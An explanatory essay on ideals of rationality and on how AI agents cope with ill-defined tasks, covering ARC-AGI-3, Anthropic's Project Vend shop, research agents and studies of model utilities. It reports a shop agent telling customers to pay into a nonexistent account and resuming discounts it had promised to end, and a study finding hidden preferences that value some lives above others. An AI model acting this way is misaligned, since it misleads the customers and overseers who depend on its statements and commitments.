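Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Chapman in 2018 in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. Chapman had said on Twitter that any form of rationalism includes the claim that there is "one weird trick" to correct thinking. The writer Julia Galef answered that there is one correct standard in theory. She said no single rule can approximate it in practice, but people can collect tricks that bring them closer to it. Chapman suggested that the real disagreement might be over whether it is good to have a standard that nobody can meet, even in principle.

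Yudkowsky defends such standards with the example of a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, whether or not anyone can find it. A walker with a poor memory may do best to follow the left-hand rule, keeping her left hand on the wall as she walks. This gets her out if the walls connect the entrance to the exit. If the maze's owner truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path, she should still turn left, because if she leaves her wall even once, she may circle an isolated block of walls forever.

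The shortest path is worth thinking about even though she shouldn't try to follow it. If it is 100 metres long and the left-hand rule takes her 400 metres, she could save up to 300 metres with a better method, such as a phone app that maps the maze. The app is an improvement because it leads to shorter walks, and we can define "shorter" without mentioning the app or the rule.

Yudkowsky also compares ideal reasoning to the Carnot limit in physics. An engine that turns heat into work can't have an efficiency above

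1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are those of its cold and hot sides, measured from absolute zero. With a hot side at 600 kelvin and a cold side at 300 kelvin, the limit is 50%. It applies equally to an engineer who uses the formula and to one who has never heard of it and works by trial and error.

Yudkowsky thinks Bayes' rule is a law of this kind. For example, the sailor whose surveyor passed the boat should put the chance that it is seaworthy at 0.75. Suppose her penalty is the square of the difference between her number and the truth, which counts as 1 if the boat is seaworthy and 0 if it isn't. Her expected penalty is 0.1875 if she says 0.75, but 0.21 if she says 0.9. Saying 0.75 gives her the lowest expected penalty, however she arrived at that number. The calculation takes her prior and the surveyor's error rates as given.

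Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that people who think in laws forget the conditions under which those laws apply. They may send someone in a wheelchair along a shortest path that includes stairs, or overlook that it would be easier to cycle round the maze. He agrees that this happens. But the shortest path is still the shortest even when it isn't the best, and he recommends being able to think in both ways.

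Similarly, the Carnot limit applies only to engines that run on heat. A fuel cell turns the energy in a fuel into electricity without burning it, so engineers who want electricity can avoid the limit by building something other than a heat engine. This is the kind of change Chapman calls meta-rational, and it doesn't break any law of physics. The two positions are therefore compatible once somebody has stated a problem, but they differ over how to choose the problem. Yudkowsky suspects there may be laws of good thinking for this choice too, though nobody knows them yet, while Chapman thinks such reasoning can't be formal.

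### What the coherence theorems assume

Yudkowsky's main evidence that probability theory and expected utility are laws is a family of results called coherence theorems. According to these theorems, an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit the two theories must be using a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

Take a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.4 and dry weather a probability of 0.4. For each of the two statements, she gets the squared penalty described above. Her total penalties, compared with those of someone who gives each a probability of 0.5, are:

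| Forecast | If it rains | If it is dry | If it hails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 0.4, dry 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Rain 0.5, dry 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If rain and dry weather are the only possibilities, another forecast does better than the forecaster's in both cases, so hers is dominated. Her mistake is that her probabilities add up to less than 1. But if hail is also possible, her forecast does better than the other one when it hails, so it is no longer dominated.

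A defender of the theorem can correctly say that the forecaster is coherent over the longer list, with 0.2 left for hail. The theorem is true for both lists, but it doesn't determine which one to use, and a forecaster who has never thought of hail can still satisfy it.

Theorems about preferences usually also assume completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has offers of a job in Paris at £51,000, the same job at £50,000, and a job in Rome. She prefers the higher salary in Paris to the lower one, but can't rank either Paris offer against Rome. If she accepts any swap she has no preference against, she might exchange the better Paris offer for Rome, then Rome for the worse Paris offer, and lose £1,000 in salary.

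She can avoid this sure loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, even though no single utility scale fits her preferences. She can't be indifferent between Rome and each Paris offer, because Rome would then be worth exactly as much as both, and one Paris offer is better than the other. Someone who wants to show that she is irrational therefore needs a further reason why she must be able to rank every pair of options.

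These premises limit what the theorems, though true, can establish about an agent whose list of outcomes is incomplete, or whose preferences are still forming, like those of an architect's client.

### Ideals that no agent could be

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that many ideals of rationality explain very little about agents inside the world. Such an ideal is defined in terms of a set of practical strategies, such as every prediction method a computer could run. The ideal is a rule that searches the whole set and follows the best strategies, or averages them according to their past success. This search takes more computation than any strategy in the set, so the ideal isn't itself one of the practical strategies. Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI uses, is an example.

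Any buildable agent is one member of the set. If averaging several models and preferring simple ones is a good idea, and a computer can do it in practice, some member of the set already does it. The ideal's only added advantage is doing it on a scale that no agent can manage. Someone might similarly describe a chess grandmaster as approximating the rule "consult every possible player and weight their moves by past performance". Her moves would resemble the rule's, but she doesn't consult all those players, and the rule doesn't explain how she finds her moves.

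This argument doesn't affect every ideal equally. A walker with a map could follow the shortest path through a maze. The best program in Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example runs on the same machine as the alternatives, and they designed it partly by calculation. They could do this because they had a short list of postcode readers with known speeds. Nobody has a comparable method for designing an agent that has to consider every computable world.

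The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar argument in *Against strong bayesianism*. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine Blockhead, a table that lists a response to every possible input. If the table contained the best actions for the next million years, Blockhead would behave like a superintelligent agent, but studying it would tell us little about how to build one, because it only looks up answers. Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian is equally unlike a thinker, since it simulates every possible universe instead of reasoning about any of them.

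Ngo also doubts that "try to be more like an ideal Bayesian" is clear advice. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, calculates its probabilities to unlimited precision, and never goes back over old evidence. A person shouldn't do any of this. The remaining advice, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, is sensible, but frequentist statisticians give it too.

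One commenter answers that memorising the equations won't improve anyone's reasoning, but that the equations can suggest useful corrections. Similarly, a book on optics doesn't improve your eyesight, but it can help you work out that a line is straight when it looks bent.

Another commenter describes a case of this at a large company. The formula in its spelling and grammar checker multiplied a prior by the evidence, each raised to a different power. The commenter saw no good reason for the difference, so they checked how the company had chosen the powers. It had tested the program partly on its training data, which made the unequal powers look better than they were. The checker improved after the company fixed the test and made the powers equal. However, someone who had worked in data journalism for a decade reports that explicit Bayesian calculation was very rarely useful there.

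These are only anecdotes, but the spelling checker illustrates Yudkowsky's point well. Knowing the ideal helped someone find a fault in a program that nobody at the company still recognised as Bayesian. The example also fits Ngo's view of where Bayesian ideas are useful, since the checker's task and its possible corrections were clear.

### Degrees of truth and unfinished theories

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, which uses the eggplant as an example, Ngo objects to dividing beliefs into statements that are each simply true or false. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. Together these imply that the Earth has no mountains. Ngo suggests judging a whole model instead by how close it is to the truth. A spherical model of the Earth is excellent for astronomy but useless for deciding where to ski.

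A commenter replies that degrees of truth don't solve the problem. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, we want to know how many metres off the figure might be. In the eggplant example, we want to know which meaning of "water" the speaker intended, and a Bayesian can treat that as another unknown and assign a probability to each meaning.

Ngo answers that there may be no fact about exactly what a statement means. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, and you ask whether she would count people who have uploaded their minds to computers. If she has never thought about this, her statement may have had no definite meaning on that point.

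The commenter accepts that some uncertainty might remain even for someone who knew every physical fact, and compares it to uncertainty about the temperature of a gas in a statistical model. In the model, temperature determines how widely the particles' speeds vary. Someone who knew the exact velocities of 100 particles could still estimate the temperature only to within about 8%. A Bayesian can therefore assign probabilities to meanings that no physical fact settles.

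Ngo's best objection is that Bayesianism doesn't explain how people come up with new theories. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit halves the remaining possibilities. This works well for identifying a stranger, since 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from eight billion. But Ngo argues that if every doctorate in fundamental physics had supplied even one bit towards a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, physicists would have found it long ago. Most of their work goes into constructing a theory that could be true, and Bayes' rule applies only when there are hypotheses to compare. Ngo therefore regards Bayesianism as a special case, useful when we have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.

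Some of his critics accept much of this. The commenter who defended the Bayesian treatment of meaning grants that Bayesianism offers almost no help in finding good models, but argues that it doesn't get in the way either. Someone who comes up with a new theory can still test it against the old one using Bayes' rule, as the cook did when he thought of the broken refrigerator.

### Knowledge without a first test

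All these standards face a much older difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. We need a reliable test to tell true beliefs from false ones, but to know that a test is reliable, we must check its answers against truths we already know. According to *The Problem of the Criterion*, the usual responses are to rely on consistency, unproved assumptions or purpose.

The writer Gordon Worley applies the problem to the defence of formal ideals. *Fundamental Uncertainty*, a review of his book of the same name, reports his argument that the case for Bayesian reasoning consists of mathematical proofs, so it can persuade only someone who already trusts such proofs. Worley thinks we avoid this circularity by choosing assumptions that help us achieve our goals, and he concludes that the truth we can know depends on what we care about.

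A commenter on Chapman's *Outline of metarationality* objects that we can't know what is useful without knowing something about reality. For instance, a thirsty person who rejects the eggplant relies on the fact that it won't quench their thirst. The reviewer of Chapman's book sensibly notes that what we care about affects which things we find out, but not whether they are true.

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, derives a policy for researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that acts in line with human interests. They can reject a plan that would have worked (a false negative) or trust a plan that will fail (a false positive). He thinks a false negative delays the benefits of AGI, while a false positive could be an existential catastrophe. If the delay loses 1 unit of value and the catastrophe loses 10,000, researchers should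 use a plan only if the odds that it works are better than 10,000 to 1. Worley therefore recommends that researchers who have to assume something they can't establish choose the assumption least likely to make them trust a bad plan.

One such assumption concerns whether moral facts exist. In Worley's example, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. Both can have what they want. But suppose an AI takes it as a moral fact that people should treat others as they want others to treat them. It reasons that since Alice wants other people not to eat cake, she can't really want it herself, and the same is true of Bob and pie, so neither gets dessert. Worley recommends an AI that leaves open whether moral facts exist. It could start from preferences that Alice and Bob share, such as one for fairness, and change its view if it learned more.

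The example shows how a confident assumption can override what people want, though a cautious AI that believed in moral facts might avoid the same mistake. Worley's policy also requires estimates of how often each assumption leads to disaster, and these are beliefs about the world that need testing too. Researchers could avoid ever trusting a bad plan by rejecting every plan, but they can't take the policy that far because Worley assumes that somebody will build AGI eventually.

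### What would count as evidence

Chapman's critics often complain that he gives them no tools. Drossbucket's *Metarationality*, a sympathetic introduction to his ideas, quotes a reader who learned Bayes' theorem, the planning fallacy and much else from rationalist writers, but found only one idea in the alternative. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone telling Archimedes not to bother with mathematical physics because people can already judge by eye where a stone will land. Mathematics has since taken over many such tasks, and Alexander hopes it can gradually do the same for good judgement. Chapman replied that he would love to have a tidy system for thinking but strongly believes there isn't one, and that looking for one distracts people from useful, untidy heuristics.

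This belief is hard to test because of how Chapman defines his terms. If a definite method is enough for a task, he counts the task as rational rather than meta-rational. The advice to estimate how long the obvious method would take is meta-rational when an advisor gives it from experience, but becomes ordinary rationality once the department makes it a rule. So no success of formal methods could refute the claim that meta-rationality has no definite method. A testable claim would be that people trained in meta-rationality get better results on messy problems than people who know only the available formal methods.

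So far, the evidence for this is thin. Chapman describes a study of mid-level executives who learned how their companies worked as a whole. Some called the experience an epiphany, others found it depressing, and about half left line management for jobs redesigning their organisations. The training changed how they saw their companies, but that doesn't show the companies did better. He also cites Norman Heatley, who invented a way of separating out penicillin and built automated laboratory equipment at a time when British biologists didn't do such things. Chapman chose this case because it succeeded, so it can't show how often people abandon a standard method and fail.

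A better test would assign teams at random to training in meta-rationality or to the same amount of training in formal methods. Each team would work on several projects, and the results would be scored by judges who didn't know which training the team had received. The standard method should work well in some of the projects, because otherwise a team could succeed by always rejecting it. Chapman writes that we don't know much about meta-rationality and that it needs far more empirical study.

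Deciding when to question a method could also lead to an endless regress, as in Savage's attempt to treat calculation as an act. Chapman says people should ideally be meta-rational all the time, but that with experience this fades into a background awareness of signs of trouble. The regress then ends in a trained habit, much as it does in Lieder and Griffiths's theory of how people choose strategies. A habit can be wrong, and Chapman doesn't claim his method comes with a guarantee.

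Someone with such habits is following a system in the sense that her brain obeys physical laws and her judgements have causes. But Chapman uses "system" to mean a set of rules that a person could print in a book and consciously follow. Skiers don't ski by following such rules, and even mathematicians rely on much more than rules. Drossbucket recalls memorising proofs as a student, unable to work out which steps a proof needed to include. Drossbucket also quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who listed language, vision and metaphor alongside logic among the abilities mathematicians use. However, a computer can check every step of a proof once mathematicians have written it out in full.

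Chapman's narrow definition makes his claim more plausible, but it also means the claim doesn't directly apply to what computers can do. A large neural network computes its output from billions of numbers, and nobody could learn to follow that computation consciously, so what the network has learned isn't a system in his sense either. Chapman's argument doesn't rule out that such a network could learn to ask the student what the new algorithm was for.

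## AI agents given ill-defined tasks in 2025 and 2026

Companies now build large neural networks into agents, programs that receive a goal in ordinary language and pursue it by searching the web, running code or sending messages. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts these agents with ordinary automation. Software that restarts a crashed server follows a policy a developer wrote beforehand. An agent built on a language model works out what to do after it receives the goal, and nobody has to give it a complete model of the task. The available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power still limit what it can do.

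Savage's cook could not begin without a table of acts and states, but an AI agent can start from an instruction like "run this shop at a profit". If the agent does well, somebody or something has turned that instruction into a problem with a definite goal and a list of things to try. The model may have done this itself, its training data may have contained a similar problem already set up, or the people and software around the model may have done it. The agent's success doesn't show which of these happened, but the difference matters a lot for how well it will do on the next ill-defined task.

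### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

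In one of the games, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. To win, the player has to turn and dip the container to match a small picture shown in the top left corner. Learning what the keys do is easier than realising that the picture is a target rather than a decoration or a score.

The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys. The games rely on things almost everyone understands, such as the fact that objects persist and collide, or that one thing can be inside another. The first level is easy and shows the player how the game works. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

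Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the play records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

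An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a middling human player finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%, so blind search scores poorly even if it eventually works. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that plays the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

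### How the scores rose

When the foundation launched the games, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% after a rescoring in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on July 24 and completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

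ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recordings to examine why two models from the spring scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the picture. GPT-5.5 treated the same game as a simulation of falling sand. It also mistook another game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, and spent its moves testing actions that would have made sense there.

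This is an observable case of the regress that Dreyfus described. The training data contained plenty of frames, and the model chose one because the screen looked similar. In a third game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for that theory to work, but the second required the player to push things and match shapes, and the model, misled by its earlier success, never recovered. The foundation used other language models to analyse the recordings, and people checked the findings. For GPT-5.5, it had to rely on a separate run that drew out the model's reasoning, so these diagnoses are less certain than the scores.

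Poor memory also explains some of the low scores. ARC Prize's standard set-up gives every model the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, the model's private reasoning disappears after every move. Once the record of a game exceeds 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappear too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old moves with summaries. ARC Prize later ran Astra both ways:

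| Model | Games | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Only ARC Prize's tests use the semi-private games, though the models' makers could in principle see the games when they pass through the makers' servers. Figures from different rows and columns are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard set-up. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, said that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers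 this acceptable if the companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

The second column of scores seems fairer for judging who sets up the problem. Keeping a model's reasoning lets it build on a guess it has already made, as a human player does without trying, but doesn't tell it what the goal is. But ARC Prize has a reason to keep the standard set-up, since it thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

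With its reasoning kept, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when the models won.

### A model that extends its own list

Astra's notes show that it invented a shorthand for each game, with symbols for the objects, what each control did and the order in which to use them. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs while it played. One game looked like a maze, so Astra wrote a program to find a way through it. When it met guards, it wrote a second program with rules for combat. Some of the guards turned out to move, so it wrote a third to predict their patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what appeared on the screen.

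The conservationist with the moth needed somebody to tell her about native plants, but Astra started with a model of the game that had no guards in it and added them after they appeared. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can't go beyond the objects and relations it starts with. Nobody had put guards, mazes or patrols into Astra's model of this game, though Roli and colleagues could reply that all three were in its training data, which is probably true. Astra still had to find out which parts of what it had learned were relevant, and the failures of earlier models at these games show that knowledge of Breakout and other familiar games isn't enough.

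This challenges the impossibility claim less than it may seem to, because the games' designers define much of the problem in advance. The grid can show 16^4,096 different pictures, too many to list, but every state is a grid of coloured cells. The player chooses from a short list of actions. Nothing changes between moves, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each game is a fairly small computer program, so it is one of the worlds to which AIXI gives some weight. ARC Prize says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

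In ARC-AGI-3, the designer has also already chosen a goal, and the model has to work out what it is. The model knows from its instructions that it can win, and the response to every move includes the number of the current level. If it guesses that it should copy the picture, and the number goes up when it does, the guess was at least good enough for that level. Simon's architect has a client with no finished house in mind, and she gets no comparable feedback when the staircase is right. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a program can infer an unstated goal from feedback, but little evidence of what it would do when the goal does not exist yet.

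### A shop in an office

In Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with the testing company Andon Labs, the agent started with a goal but had to work out what the goal required. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, chat with customers and write to suppliers. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

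The model found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for dangerous items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. When someone jokingly asked for tungsten cubes, it stocked them and sold them for less than they cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. On an item that costs $2 and sells for $2.50, a 25% discount turns a 50-cent profit into a loss of about 12 cents. When someone pointed out the problem, the model said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

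The model could have done the arithmetic for any of these decisions. Anthropic suspected that training it as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the model learned to treat the person writing to it as someone to help, and it applied that frame to customers who were bargaining. This resembles GPT-5.5's mistake with Breakout.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, in which it replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also provided better tools, including customer records and the cost of each item in stock. A second agent acted as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks when it lost money became rare.

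The chief executive seems to deserve little of the credit. It reduced the discounts, but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought it had helped more to make the shopkeeper look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a product. The shopkeeper then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. This rule is about as formal as a checklist can be, but people wrote it after watching the shop lose money. The same kind of rule would have saved Chapman's graduate student a week.

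A rule about prices doesn't help with other surprises. In the second phase, an employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The model had probably met this law in its training data, since it is popular trivia, and might well have described it correctly if asked. But nothing in the conversation had been about the law. The agents needed to take account of a fact they had no reason to look up, as Dennett did when making his midnight turkey sandwich.

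It's hard to tell what made Project Vend's second phase better, because the model, tools and procedures all changed together. The project was also a demonstration in a friendly office, where many customers tried to trick the shopkeeper for fun. An ordinary shop has fewer customers like this, and gets less help from people who want it to keep going.

### Research without an answer key

A research project has no simple measure of progress, such as a level count or a bank balance. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received research questions from unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers or remember them from training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated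 one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

The engineering can be checked by running the program to see whether it crashes. Whether an experiment answers the question is a matter of judgement, and here the people who had asked the question were the judges. A result can fall short because the analysis contains a mistake or because the experiment answers a different question from the one that mattered. Only the second is a failure to frame the problem, and agents that write working code can fail in this way just as easily as they can produce good research.

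Two projects are too few to support a general conclusion, and authors may prefer an approach that resembles their own. A better test would use reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had written the report. It would also give some agents the authors' hypothesis and measure of success, and others only the question. If only the first group produced acceptable work, the difficulty would lie in setting up the problem.

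### Finding out who set up the problem

*DiG-bench* (2026) measures agents' progress in text-based games with and without the rules. Suppose an agent wins 90 games in 100 when it has the rules and 30 when it doesn't. Most of its failures without the rules then come from not discovering how the games work. If it wins 35 with the rules and 30 without them, it plays badly even when the problem is defined for it, and better discovery would hardly help. *DiG-bench* also rewrote five of the ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text to see how much of the difficulty came from seeing and reasoning about space. The text versions could not reproduce the games exactly, because some of the puzzles are about space.

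An agent that wins a game without being given the rules might still have been trained on similar games. This seems to have happened with the two earlier ARC tests, in which a system had to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. The models received the grids as numbers, but while solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use those colours, though the model's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also suspects that a company can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on the solutions, leaving the model little to work out in the real test.

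The same could have happened with the games between March and September. ARC Prize tries to make this harder by keeping 110 of the games private and designing them to be unlike the 25 public ones. It also requires each game to be new. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a sensible way to measure novelty, but it compares the games only with one another, not with any games a company may have generated for training.

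A more direct test of this would use pairs of games that look alike but have different rules. One game might be Breakout, and the other might look the same but reward the player for leaving the bricks alone. A model that relies on remembered games should do well at the first and badly at the second, while a model that works out the rules from what happens should need only a few extra moves at the second. The designer could also change the winning condition halfway through a game without telling the model, and count how many moves it spends pursuing the old goal.

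Researchers can find out what the surrounding software contributes by running the same model with and without it. ARC Prize hired researchers to build such software for three of the public games, then tried it on the others. In a variant of one game, software from Duke University raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another, the score stayed at 0.0%. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that engineering for familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But the game with the large improvement was not one of the three the researchers had worked on, so the software must have supplied something useful beyond them. It let the model write programs to search its record of past moves, which is more like giving it a good memory than a hint about the goal.

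Other software gives the model a method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results that the foundation hasn't checked, includes a system called Tycho with a reported score of 100% on the public games. Tycho can turn the model's theory of the game into a program and test it for errors before planning with it. Another entry, Retrodict, requires a theory to account for every move so far before the agent makes another. Either rule would have stopped Opus 4.7 from carrying on with its theory of teleporting. People who know how science works and who knew the public games devised these rules, but neither rule specifies the goal of any game.

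Project Vend could separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tools and procedures by running four shops, with the old and new models each using the old and new tools and procedures. If the old model made a profit once it had to look up prices, most of the credit would belong to the people who wrote that rule. The model would deserve the credit if the new one made a profit without the rule. Even then, it might have learned how shops work from its training data, though that wouldn't count against it, since human shopkeepers also learn this from other people. Events that aren't part of running a shop, like the contract for onions, better test whether a model can do more than apply that knowledge.

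### Whether language models have utilities

The discussion so far concerns the acts and states in a decision table. Formal theories also assume that an agent has stable preferences over outcomes. In *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) include this among four conditions for a rational AI agent, which must be able to rank its options, base its decisions on facts, avoid contradicting itself and ignore irrelevant context. They reported that language models often fell short and described ways to compensate, such as passing calculations to other programs or adding an explicit utility function. With such a function, an agent's consistent preferences could come from the engineer who added it.

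Mazeika and colleagues asked in *Utility Engineering* (2025) whether models have preferences of their own. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a sum of money to political events and people's deaths. They then showed a model two at a time and asked which one it preferred. They repeated each question, and reversed the order of the options, because a model's answers can vary. Then they looked for the utilities that best fitted the answers. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

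P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the two into a probability by means of the bell curve. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and that the model picks A over B in 84% of cases and B over C in 84%. The average utilities are then one unit apart each time, so A is two units above C, and the model should pick A over C in 98% of cases. If it picks C half of the time instead, no set of utilities fits its answers well.

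The utilities described the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rare in the largest models. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's fitted utilities implying that a life in some countries was worth several times as much as a life in others, an answer the model would be unlikely to give if asked directly.

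Nobody had programmed these utilities, so the study is evidence that training can make a model's choices more like those of the formal agent. But the model had to choose an option in each question. The job-seeker who can't rank Paris against Rome would also have to name one, and a researcher who asked her often enough could calculate a utility for each. Completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options, is therefore partly built into the method. A model that had no view about two outcomes and answered at random would seem to find them equally good.

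Later studies found that models' answers depend on how the questions are asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural values were unstable across different formats of the same questions. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in particular situations, and found that a minor change to the prompt could often reverse a choice. Mazeika and colleagues had averaged over some changes of this kind, such as the order of the options. Averaging gives a cleaner estimate of a model's overall tendency, but an agent in a shop gets each request once, in the customer's own words. The results are compatible if a model's average ranking is fairly consistent but its individual choices depart from that ranking a lot.

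In *Utility Engineering*, the researchers chose the outcomes to be ranked, and even a perfectly consistent ranking would cover only those. The shopkeeper was ready to buy the onions because it had classed the deal as a profitable contract, not because its preferences were inconsistent. It could have always ranked a profitable contract above no contract, and no contract above an illegal one, and still been ready to buy them.
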